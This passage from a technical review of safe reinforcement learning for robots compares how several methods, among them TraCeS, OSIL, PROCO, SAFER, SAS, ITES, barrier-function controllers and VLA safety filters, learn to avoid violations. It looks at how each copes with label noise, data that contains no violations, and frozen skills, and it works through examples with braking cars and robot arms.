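Low and colleagues tested this on 12 simulated tasks, in which the agent practised online without seeing the true costs or the cost limit, which was 25 per run. Agents trained with TraCeS had an average cost below 25 on every task, while those trained with a simpler network that estimated the costs and the limit directly exceeded 25 on seven. TraCeS needed between about 2,600 and 8,800 labelled runs per task, and a single run could have many labels. On the MuJoCo robots, the labeller gave a verdict every 20 steps,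 or 50 in a full run of 1,000 steps.

When 5,000 runs were each labelled only once, at the end, the average cost was 16.6 on Ant and 6.2 on CarRun, but 26.6 on AntRun and 50.8 on HalfCheetah. Checkpoints evidently matter more on some tasks than on others.

The costs that TraCeS inferred peaked near the moment when the true total passed 25, which is when the safety label changed. The robot may have made its mistake earlier, and TraCeS relies on an ordinary cost critic to trace the cost back to earlier actions.

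In a small test, a human labelled runs of HalfCheetah, which had to stay upright for 150 steps. Training used 100 labelled runs and was repeated with three random seeds. TraCeS agents then stayed upright in 20 of 30 test runs, compared with 15 and 10 for two rival methods. This is encouraging, but 30 runs are too few to show how large the advantage is.

### Learning from fifty bad trajectories

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) use even less labelling in *OSIL*. Their system learns from 50 trajectories marked as non-preferred and a larger unmarked set whose costs range from low to high. It is not given the reward or cost values, and it trains without interacting with the environment. Because most unmarked trajectories earn high rewards, the researchers assume that imitating them will accomplish the task.

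A network assigns each step a cost between 0 and 1. Training repeatedly pairs a five-step piece of a marked trajectory with a piece of an unmarked one, and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train the network to give the marked piece a higher cost. Many of these comparisons are wrong, because the marked piece may show harmless behaviour and the unmarked set contains dangerous trajectories, including the marked ones themselves. But over many comparisons, behaviour that is more common in the marked set than in the unmarked set gets a higher cost. Positive-unlabelled learning uses a similar idea. A critic then estimates the cost-to-go, and the policy learns to imitate the unmarked set with a penalty for high estimated cost.

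On six simulated tasks from the DSRL benchmark, OSIL had costs comparable to those of a policy trained with the true rewards and costs. Burnwal and colleagues report that it did nearly 2.8 times better than the best rival. Their cost scale sets zero at the cost of that policy, so the 2.8 figure is not a ratio of violations.

The marks were also more accurate than a person's would be, because Burnwal and colleagues picked the 50 marked trajectories at random from high-reward trajectories whose true cost was in the top 30 percent. On Point-Circle2, in which a robot circles close to boundaries it must not cross, safety declined as they reduced the number of marked trajectories from 50 to 5.

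When the marked trajectories were both dangerous and unsuccessful, neither OSIL nor any of the methods compared with it learned a safe policy on the two tasks tried. Burnwal and colleagues point out that there are many ways to fail at a task and that 50 examples cover few of them. A mark on a whole trajectory also doesn't show whether the problem was the danger or the failure.

### Experiments with deliberate errors

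Low and colleagues used 1,000 labelled runs for each agent and flipped a share of the safety labels at random. The table gives the trained agents' average cost, for which the limit is 25.

| Verdicts flipped | Ant | Hopper | AntRun | CarRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.3 | 18.0 | 23.0 | 21.4 |
| 5% | 15.9 | 33.9 | 21.0 | 17.8 |
| 10% | 24.4 | 27.3 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| 20% | 17.2 | 49.0 | 25.8 | 27.4 |

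The TraCeS paper describes its method as robust to moderate noise. That is fair for three of the tasks, but on Hopper the method exceeded the limit at every noise level. The standard deviation of its Hopper results also rose from 4.7 without noise to 55.2 at 20 percent noise. On AntRun, noise mainly affected the reward, which fell from 494 to 310.

Randomly flipped labels are probably the easiest errors to tolerate. A run that becomes unacceptable stays unacceptable, so if one checkpoint is marked unacceptable and the next ten are marked acceptable, the first label is almost certainly wrong. The network's product of factors can never rise, so it cannot fit such a sequence exactly and tends to smooth over the error. This does not help when a labeller consistently overlooks one kind of contact, because those errors don't produce contradictory labels.

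In a similar test on Point-Circle2, Burnwal and colleagues replaced some of OSIL's marked trajectories with ones from the unmarked set. OSIL still outperformed the other methods when they replaced 20 percent, and its performance declined as they increased the share to 50 percent. On this task, the average cost is 248 for marked trajectories and 130 for unmarked ones. Replacing 20 percent of the marked trajectories at random narrows the gap from 118 to about 94, and replacing half narrows it to 59. Comparisons between the two sets become less informative, but the marked set still has a higher cost on average.

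Neither method learns skills for reuse on other tasks. In the closest test in skill learning, by Lin and Brown, flipped preference labels made safety worse. Researchers seem to have argued about how faulty labels on single steps affect a skill space, but not to have measured the effect.

The effect of label errors would be fairly simple to measure in simulation. An experimenter could corrupt SAFER's labels, retrain the decoder, refit the bound, and count violations using the simulator's record of contacts. The overall error rate would be the same whether the labels missed 400 contacts at random or 400 of a single kind, so comparing the two cases would show how much the pattern of errors matters.

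### Recordings without violations

Careful operators of dangerous machines record few violations or none. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that SAFER may be unable to learn safety constraints that generalise if no records of past failures exist and a simulator cannot supply them. Without unsafe examples, the contrastive objective loses its unsafe term and the decoder becomes that of contextual PARROT, which was less safe than SAFER. The procedure for fitting the bound also finds no unsafe actions at any width, so it accepts even the widest bound.

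Recordings without violations can still contain dangerous states. Suppose a test driver always takes over before a crash, and the recording ends at the takeover. The last recorded state might be the braking car at 19 metres, which has broken no rule but can no longer stop in time. A system that treats every recorded state as safe will learn the wrong label for this one.

One response is to treat unfamiliar states as probably unsafe. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) study an agent that practises with visible rewards and hidden costs, as in SAFER, and has only safe demonstrations of the task. A classifier estimates how likely each state is to belong among the demonstrated ones. In states that do not seem to belong, a penalty replaces the reward, and training lowers any value estimate that exceeds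 the estimate for the closest demonstrated state. This discourages the agent from leaving familiar states for a high reward.

They assess states one at a time because judging the whole trajectory is too strict, since a single unfamiliar step can make all of it count as unsafe. Transfer is a problem because a new container can make every state unfamiliar, whether or not it is dangerous.

### Generating the missing violations

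*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents PROCO, a five-step system that gets the missing information from a written safety rule.

1. A language model reads a description of the state variables and the safety rule, and writes a cost function that is deliberately stricter than the rule.
2. PROCO checks the function on up to 100 real unsafe samples, all of which it should flag, and on the safe recordings, of which it should flag a share within a chosen range. If the function fails, the language model gets the results and tries again.
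3. Several networks learn from the safe recordings how each action changes the state.
4. Starting from recorded states, the current policy acts for a few steps inside this learned model, with added noise for variety. PROCO keeps only the imagined runs that reach a flagged state.
5. A hazard critic of the kind that FISOR uses learns from the recordings and the imagined runs together. For imagined steps, it uses the most dangerous next state that any of the networks predicts.

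An existing offline method then trains its policy on the real recordings, using this critic to judge safety.

A strict cost function compensates for errors in the learned model, which accumulate with every predicted step. For the car at 19 metres, the model would have to predict 16 steps of full braking to reach the crash. If the cost function flags any car within 10 metres of an obstacle as unsafe, the model needs to predict only about six steps. However, the cost function then also flags a car parked safely nine metres away.

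Xue and colleagues removed the unsafe data from 17 Safety-Gymnasium datasets, except for the 100 samples per task kept for checking, and added PROCO to three existing methods, LSPC, FISOR and CAPS. CAPS normally works with an adjustable cost limit. The table shows averages over the 17 tasks, with costs divided by a limit of 10.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
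| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |

Without violations to learn from, all three methods were unsafe on nearly every task. PROCO cut their average costs by 79, 86 and 94 percent. Xue and colleagues report improvements of more than 400 percent, but those figures appear to be the drop in cost as a percentage of the cost limit.

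The rewards fell by half for LSPC and by more than 70 percent for the other two. On five of the 15 tasks where FISOR with PROCO met the limit, its reward was 0.03 or less, on a scale where zero is the worst return in the dataset. Some of these agents were therefore safe but accomplished almost nothing. All the tests used the task from the recordings, so they do not show whether imagined violations would help a decoder used for new tasks.

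When Xue and colleagues added real unsafe data back, PROCO remained much safer than FISOR alone as long as violations were scarce. With all the unsafe data restored, PROCO was safer but earned somewhat less reward.

### A wrong rule or a wrong model

If the written rule leaves out a hazard, the cost function will probably not count it as a violation in any imagined run. The 100 unsafe samples catch the omission only if they include that hazard. A hazard behind 1 percent of violations has a 37 percent chance of being absent from 100 random samples. In ablations, safety was poor when Xue and colleagues either skipped these checks or did not ask for a function stricter than the rule. Cost functions written by DeepSeek R1 also gave worse safety than those by o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro, although newer models have since overtaken all three.

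If the model of the environment is wrong, the agent can mistake safe states for ones where a violation is inevitable and earn less reward, or fail to recognise the states where one is and become less safe. Safety declined as the imagined runs got longer on the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn, but run length made little difference on the velocity tasks, where the model was fairly accurate.

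Xue and colleagues argue that even a bad model cannot make a policy less safe than it would be without PROCO. Their theorem shows that if PROCO lowers the hazard estimate for a recorded state, the estimate stays above zero, so the state still counts as infeasible. The theorem applies to the critic's estimates, not to the robot's behaviour. A policy trained with a changed critic can end up in different states, and in some of their experiments it was less safe. On Walker2d, adding PROCO raised LSPC's normalised cost from 0.00 to 2.08 and CAPS's from 0.39 to 2.83, taking both over the limit. On Hopper, LSPC's cost rose from 2.19 to 5.86.

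PROCO also needs states that a written rule can refer to, such as positions and speeds. SAFER's states are camera images, so a rule about touching the container would first need a vision system to locate the gripper and the walls. Xue and colleagues leave visual tasks to future work.

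## What a fixed set of skills cannot do

Once the decoder's weights are frozen, a new task may require behaviour that no skill provides. Training the skills on more recordings would prevent some of these failures, but not all of them, because frozen skills cannot adapt to a new situation.

### Coverage loss and learning loss

Let J(π*) be the return of the best safe policy on the new task, J(π_skill) the best return that any choice among the frozen skills can reach, and J(π̂) the return of the trained agent. The agent's loss then splits into two parts:

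J(π*) − J(π̂) = [ J(π*) − J(π_skill) ] + [ J(π_skill) − J(π̂) ].

The first bracket is the coverage loss, which no choice of skills can avoid. The second is the learning loss, which comes from imperfect training of the high-level policy.

Suppose a delivery robot's best safe route earns 20 points, but no training trajectory contains it. The best route its skills can produce earns 10, and the trained robot earns 8. The coverage loss is 10 and the learning loss is 2, so more practice with the same skills can gain at most 2 points. The coverage loss can't be read from the training curve, which would level off at 8 whether the best safe route earned 8 or 20. In simulation, researchers could roughly estimate it by training a second agent on raw actions with the true safety signal.

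The decoder also affects how much of the loss comes from coverage and how much from learning. If no recording shows a gripper opening, an autoencoder may have no latent vector for that action, which is a coverage loss. PARROT's flow can in principle produce any action, so its failure to open the gripper was a learning loss. SAFER's latent bound excludes the improbable vectors, so the loss becomes a coverage loss.

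### OPAL's bound

Ajay and colleagues proved a limit on the coverage loss of OPAL, whose skills last ten steps. In simplified form, it is

J(π*) − J(π_skill) ≤ C ξ ( ζ + √(ε/2) ).

π* is the best policy for reward alone, ignoring safety costs. C depends on the discount factor and the largest reward. ζ is the average distance between π* and the policies that produced the recordings, on a scale from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for no overlap. ε combines the decoder's error in reproducing the recordings with an allowance for limited data. ξ is an upper bound on how much more often π* visits any state than that state appears in the recordings. The result holds with high probability.

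The theorem assumes that ξ is finite, so the recordings must include every state that the best policy visits. The delivery robot's best route does not meet this condition, so the theorem gives no finite bound.

The bound can also be very loose for mixed data. If 5 percent of the recordings follow the best policy and the rest do something entirely different, ζ is 0.95, even though the decoder may have learned the best behaviour perfectly. This is because ζ measures the distance to the average recorded policy, while a high-level policy needs only one good skill in each state.

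### Training with less data

Zhang and Guo tested SSkP, their system for predicting the risk of each skill, with all, half, a fifth and a tenth of the demonstrations. They scored it by the ratio of reward to violations, as in their main comparison, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Share of the recordings | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23.5 ± 16.0 | 8.9 ± 1.9 |
| 50% | 19.3 ± 9.3 | 8.0 ± 1.2 |
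| 20% | 15.1 ± 10.6 | 6.2 ± 1.2 |
| 10% | 10.1 ± 6.8 | 4.9 ± 0.9 |

With a tenth of the data, the score dropped by 57 percent on Ant and 44 percent on Hopper. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, the drop on Hopper is about four standard errors, but the drop on Ant is less than two. A lower score can mean less reward, more falls, or both. Like SSkP's other experiments, this one does not test transfer.

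SSkP learns its skills, its skill prior and its risk predictor from the same recordings, so a smaller dataset can weaken all three. The experiment therefore doesn't distinguish between recordings that lack a useful manoeuvre and recordings that lack a hazard. A car whose recordings contain no left turns may have to make three right turns instead, which is slower but safe. If the recordings contain no icy roads, the car may drive onto ice at full speed, and it may even earn more reward than a careful driver until it crashes, so the danger wouldn't show in the reward curve beforehand.

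An agent mostly earns less reward when its recordings lack a behaviour, but is less safe when they lack a hazard. Emergency manoeuvres are an exception, because a car without a hard-braking skill is less safe even if it recognises every hazard. More recordings of competent driving add behaviours but few hazards, and recordings without violations may never show a hazard's consequences. An experimenter could separate the two effects by removing every recording of one behaviour in one test and every recording of one hazard in another.

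### Safe skills in an unsafe sequence

A decoder might be trained on many recordings of two driving skills. In one, the car accelerates from 10 to 20 m/s on a straight road. In the other, it takes a bend with a radius of 30 metres at 10 m/s. Both are safe at every step. A car moving at speed v round a bend of radius r needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r, which is about 3.3 m/s² here. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s², the car has more grip than it needs.

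Suppose the high-level policy chooses the bend skill straight after the acceleration skill. The car enters the bend at 20 m/s and needs a sideways acceleration of 13.3 m/s², so it slides off the road. The danger comes from starting the bend skill in a state where the acceleration skill ended. Nobody could have predicted this from either skill's safety labels, since every recorded step was safe.

A sequence of two skills is safe only if the second is safe from every state in which the first can end. Twenty skills make 400 ordered pairs, and recordings test few of them. For example, drivers who always slow down before a bend never record the dangerous pair, driving fast and then turning. Lin and Brown's safety proof assumes that any sequence of safe skills is also safe, which is not true here.

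Giving the decoder the current speed may not help, because no recording shows how to take that bend at 20 m/s. SSkP's risk predictor accounts for the starting state, so it could rate the bend skill as risky at high speed, but only if it had learned from similar cases.

### Ten actions from one observation

With SPiRL and SSkP, a robot carries out all ten actions of a skill without using any new information about its surroundings. A car that makes ten decisions per second would drive this way for one second.

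Suppose the car has just started a ten-step skill for cruising at 20 m/s when the bend comes into view 12 metres ahead. To stay on the road, it must slow to about 15.5 m/s, which takes 8 metres at a braking rate of 10 m/s². If the policy can choose again after one step, the car still has 10 metres in which to brake, but if the policy must wait for the skill to finish, the car travels 20 metres and enters the bend before the policy can choose to brake.

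OPAL's decoder receives the current state at every step, so it can adjust its actions to a bend or an obstacle even though the skill vector stays the same. However, these adjustments are reliable only when they resemble those in the recordings. SAFER goes further by choosing a new latent vector at every step.

Choosing skills more often has drawbacks. A 1,000-step task requires 100 choices with ten-step skills and 1,000 with one-step skills, and OPAL's advantage disappeared when its skills lasted only one step. In SSkP, each choice also requires 3,072 risk predictions, so choosing at every step would take about ten times as much computation as choosing every ten steps.

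### Learned endings

A skill could instead end when its part of the task is done. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes LOKI, which learns where skills end from 71 trajectories of a simulated arm in a kitchen. Each trajectory is labelled with its overall task, but not with the points where one skill stops and the next starts.

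LOKI first divides the trajectories into movements specific to one task and movements that several tasks share. It then looks for sudden rises in an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which tend to occur when one movement ends and another begins. If two neighbouring segments have similar latent vectors, LOKI merges them. Finally, a classifier learns to distinguish the last state of each segment from the other states, and the arm moves on to its next skill when the classifier's output passes a threshold.

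Zhu and colleagues found that the classifier was 93.7 percent accurate on held-out states, allowing an error of four steps either side of the true boundary. That may be good enough for opening a cupboard, but the car travels 8 metres in four steps at 20 m/s.

The classifier learns where demonstrators finished a movement but does not learn when continuing would be dangerous. If nobody reached into the arm's path during the recordings, it has not learned to stop for a hand. If it misses an ending, the skill can also run indefinitely, which cannot happen with fixed-length skills, so a designer would want to add a time limit. LOKI follows a fixed order of skills for each task, so ending a skill early does not let it choose a safer one. Zhu and colleagues tested the skills' boundaries and accuracy but did not test their safety.

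### Corrections to the decoded action

Another remedy leaves the decoder frozen but lets a second network adjust its output. Rana, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Residual Skill Policies*, add a learned correction to each decoded action:

a = f(z; s) + δ(s, z).

If a recorded grasp ends slightly too far to the left for a new object, a correction can move it right. The correction has little influence early in training, so the skills guide exploration, but it gains influence as training continues. The method learned better than existing skill-based methods on four simulated manipulation tasks that differed from the recorded ones.

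The correction is added after the safety-trained decoder has produced an action, so it can make a safe action unsafe. For example, if an action clears the container wall by 2 millimetres, a 3-millimetre correction towards the wall causes a collision. If the correction network learns only from the task reward, as SAFER's high-level policy does, it will make that correction whenever doing so saves time.

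Limiting the size of each correction helps only partly, because small corrections can accumulate. If the arm's commands are small displacements, ten corrections of 1 millimetre can move the arm 10 millimetres off course, unless the decoder steers it back. The designer has to leave a large enough safety margin around the skills or check that each corrected action is safe before the robot uses it.

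### Choosing behaviour at test time

Han, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, introduce a method called SAS that adapts behaviour to the starting situation without changing any weights. It uses a transformer that predicts actions from the preceding states and actions, together with a learned model that predicts the next state. Before the robot moves, SAS prepares a short imagined history, or prompt:

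1. The transformer imagines several runs from the real starting state. SAS scores each step by its energy, −log ρ, where ρ estimates how often the policy would visit that state and take that action.
2. It finds the highest energy in each run and selects the run where this is lowest. The few steps leading up to that peak become a provisional prompt.
3. The transformer imagines more runs with this prompt. SAS selects the run that most often satisfies a Lyapunov condition, meaning that a score derived from the energy does not rise from one step to the next. A short piece of this run becomes the final prompt.

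The transformer then acts as if the prompt were its own recent history. Han and colleagues interpret this as inferring a high-level policy over latent skills, although the system, unlike SAFER, has no separate skill decoder.

SAS was tested on 12 Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a transformer that had already learned from recorded costs. It lowered the average normalised cost from 1.18 to 0.895, where 1 is the limit, and hardly changed the average reward. The number of tasks within the limit rose from three to nine. However, the cost increased on three tasks, including PointGoal1, where it was already over the limit.

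SAS treats common behaviour as safe. Han and colleagues say it works because the expert demonstrations in these datasets are concentrated in safe regions. If most of the recorded arms scraped the container, SAS would favour scraping. Their test on mediocre recordings of the Hopper robot shows the limit of this approach, since every run ended in failure with or without SAS.

They also prove a bound on the probability that the selected run leaves a region defined by the energy. That run is imagined, so the bound does not limit the probability of a real violation, which also depends on the model's accuracy and on whether the common behaviour was safe. The tests used the tasks the transformers had trained on, so they show adaptation to new starting states but not to new goals.

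### A low-level policy that keeps learning

The most direct way to avoid this rigidity is to leave the lower level trainable. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) describes ITES, which learns both levels during practice and uses no recorded skills. Its high-level policy chooses a nearby position as a subgoal, and its low-level policy learns to reach it.

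A cost model estimates the probability that a position is safe, and a world model predicts how actions change the state. During training, the world model simulates the low-level policy taking a random number of steps towards its subgoal, and the policy is rewarded for ending in a safe state. The high-level policy is rewarded for choosing safe subgoals and has a critic that estimates the cost for the rest of the episode.

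With ITES, a simulated four-legged robot reached its goal in a C-shaped maze in 88 percent of episodes and spent an average of 15.2 steps too close to the walls, below the limit of 25. ITES also stayed within the safety limits in two other tasks, succeeding 35 percent of the time in a W-shaped maze and 42 percent of the time when an arm had to push an object. In the C-shaped maze, the robots trained with several rival methods without subgoals spent few steps too close to the walls because they stayed still.

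Choosing safe subgoals does not prevent unsafe sequences if the low-level policy is free to take any path to them. When Gorbov and colleagues removed the low-level safety term in an ablation, costs varied more from run to run because the robot could break the rule on the way to a safe subgoal.

The world model limits how far ahead the low-level policy can check. In a version without subgoals, Gorbov and colleagues could not extend the imagined runs beyond ten steps because the model's predictions diverged. The braking car described earlier crashes 16 steps after its mistake, so a ten-step check would miss the crash. The high-level cost critic could still account for such delayed crashes if its estimates were accurate.

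ITES gives up the main advantage of SAFER's design, which is that the agent can practise a new task without a safety signal. ITES first takes 30,000 random steps to train its two models, then needs a real safety signal throughout practice. A limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode may be acceptable in a simulated maze but not for a robot working beside people.

### Skills that solve for constraints

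A skill can adapt without further learning if it calculates a safe action at every step. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, do this with control barrier functions. A barrier function b(s) is zero or more in safe states, such as the gap between two vehicles minus the smallest gap allowed. In its simplest form, the controller must choose an action for which

db/dt ≥ −αb,

where α is a positive constant. If α is 0.5 per second and the margin b is 10 metres, the margin may shrink by at most 5 metres per second. At 2 metres, it may shrink by at most 1 metre per second. The permitted speed of approach falls to zero at the boundary, so a system that always meets the condition never crosses it. The drivers of real vehicles control acceleration, not the gap itself, so Ahmad and colleagues use an extended version that applies the same idea to the rate of change.

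At each step, a vehicle solves a small optimisation problem to find the controls that best carry out its current skill while meeting the barrier condition for every relevant vehicle and road boundary. A network learns the parameters of this problem, including how cautiously the vehicle approaches each boundary, but it cannot remove the conditions. A high-level policy chooses which skill each vehicle uses.

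With Ahmad and colleagues' method, 93 to 99 percent of vehicles reached their destinations on five simulated road layouts with 15 to 40 vehicles, depending on the layout and the training algorithm. The best rival method on each layout achieved 11 to 85 percent. Without the barrier functions, success fell to 14 percent at an intersection and zero on the other four layouts. The rivals lacked the vehicle model and the explicit constraints, so the comparison shows the value of that knowledge more than which learning algorithm is better.

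They also tested whether skills could be reused on other road layouts. They trained the skills at an intersection, then trained new high-level policies to use them on a merging road and a roundabout. The success rate was 96 percent on both, compared with 99 percent for skills trained on each layout. They did not test the bottleneck and tollgate layouts, where the vehicles receive different observations.

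With the parameters of the optimisation problem held fixed, the success rate was 52 percent on the merging road and zero elsewhere. But Ahmad and colleagues set those parameters at the extremes of the permitted range, so well-chosen fixed values might have done much better.

The safety theorem holds only if the barrier conditions can always be met. For the braking car at 19 metres, no controller can meet them. The theorem also relies on a correct model of the vehicle, but the experiments used an approximate one. Even with a 99 percent success rate per vehicle, at least one of 40 vehicles in traffic would fail in about a third of runs, assuming failures are independent.

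This approach replaces safety labels with formulas. That works for distances between vehicles, but a rule against aggressive driving has no obvious barrier function.

### Post-training large robot models

Vision–language–action models raise the same choice between changing a policy and restraining it. These models take camera images and a written instruction, output robot actions, and learn mainly by imitating demonstrations. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested them in simulation against eight kinds of safety rule, including limits on contact force, on how far the robot may move other objects and on how much it may tilt what it carries. Fifteen models had success rates above 90 percent on tabletop tasks, yet each broke at least one rule in 18 to 28 percent of runs.

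Fan and colleagues then used the rules to improve the model π0.5. They recorded 1,600 of its runs and formed 607 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe run from the same starting state. Both runs in a pair completed the task, so the task reward would not have distinguished them. They used direct preference optimisation to adjust a small set of added weights, making the actions in the safe runs more likely relative to those in the unsafe ones.

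On 200 test runs from new starting states, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0 to 90.8 percent, averaged over three training runs, while the success rate fell from 99.5 to 98.7 percent. Results varied between training runs, and the best reached 94.5 percent safe runs and completed every task. The tasks were the same as in training, so this does not test transfer to new tasks.

The pairs give the model a cleaner comparison than SAFER's objective, which usually combines safe and unsafe actions from different situations. They also bring back the problem of coverage, because each pair needs a successful run that is safe. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by all nine models tested broke a rule, so preferences between those runs could not teach a model to do the task safely. Fan and colleagues note that such a result may also mean the rule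 is too strict for the task.

### Filters that accept a rule in words

A runtime filter checks each action before the robot carries it out, without changing the model's weights. This is attractive when the safety rule changes between users or rooms. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a filter that takes the rule as text, such as an instruction to avoid the milk box.

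The filter's critic estimates how close the robot will come to breaking the rule if it takes the proposed action and then acts as safely as it can. If the estimated margin is too small, the filter samples alternatives from a safety policy and from small variations on the original action. It then chooses the one closest to the original that passes the test. FOCAL's hazard critic estimates something similar, but for one fixed rule.

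In a simulated task where an arm had to move a block past several objects, the original controller always succeeded but hit a forbidden object in 76 percent of runs. A filter that used camera images reduced collisions to 46 percent, but success also fell to 40 percent. When Tabbara and colleagues gave the filter exact object positions instead, success rose to 60 percent but collisions stayed at 46 percent, so poor vision can't explain most of the remaining collisions on this task. In a table-wiping task, the image-based filter reduced collisions only from 84 to 72 percent, while the share of dirt wiped fell from 62 to 6 percent.

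They also tested whether the filter followed the wording of the rule. The controller moved towards either a forbidden object or one that the rule did not mention. In the block-moving scenes, the arm touched the forbidden object in 26 percent of runs and the other one in 74 percent, so the filter clearly distinguished between them. With objects absent from the filter's training, the figures were 52 and 60 percent, a much smaller difference. The filter accepts new rules in words, but in this test it enforced them poorly when they mentioned unfamiliar objects.

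The wording also has to match something the critic has learned to measure. Tabbara and colleagues trained the critic with exact distances from the simulator because the vision–language models they tried were unreliable at judging failure. The best of the eleven models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56 percent of failures, though newer models may do better.

Post-training reduced π0.5's success very little compared with the reduction from this filter. But the two experiments used different tasks and rules, and π0.5 was already safe in 85 percent of runs. Post-training also requires new labels and training when the rule changes, which the filter is designed to avoid.

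### Unfamiliar states after an intervention

Part of the loss of success may occur because a filter's corrections lead to situations missing from the demonstrations. Suppose every demonstration shows an arm moving straight to a cup, and a filter lifts the arm over a bottle in its way. The arm avoids the bottle, but it is now in a position that no demonstration contains, and the model may fail to reach the cup from there.

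One way to avoid this is to let the filter slow the robot down but not change its path. The states remain familiar, but if the obstacle does not move, the robot can only wait. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, let the filter change the path. They prepare the model for the consequences by using part of a fixed budget of demonstrations to show different ways of doing the same task, such as curved paths and paths that pass to the left or right. These demonstrations need no obstacles. If the hazard is known in advance, the demonstrators can also show several ways round it.

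In tests on a physical robot arm, the filter and the varied demonstrations raised the share of runs that were both safe and successful from 0 percent for the original models to as much as 90 percent. Huang and colleagues also report that varied demonstrations consistently worked better than repeated demonstrations of the usual path for both models.

Adding demonstrations provably brings the training data closer to the states the robot will meet under the filter, as long as the new demonstrations are closer to those states than the old ones were. That condition is hard to check in advance because the states depend on the filter, the model and the obstacles together, so a demonstrator can only guess which detours will be useful.

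A filter after SAFER's decoder would cause the same problem. It could stop the arm from touching the container, but the next camera image might be unlike any in the recordings, and the frozen decoder would still have to produce an action from it. Varied demonstrations would have to be in the dataset before the decoder was trained.
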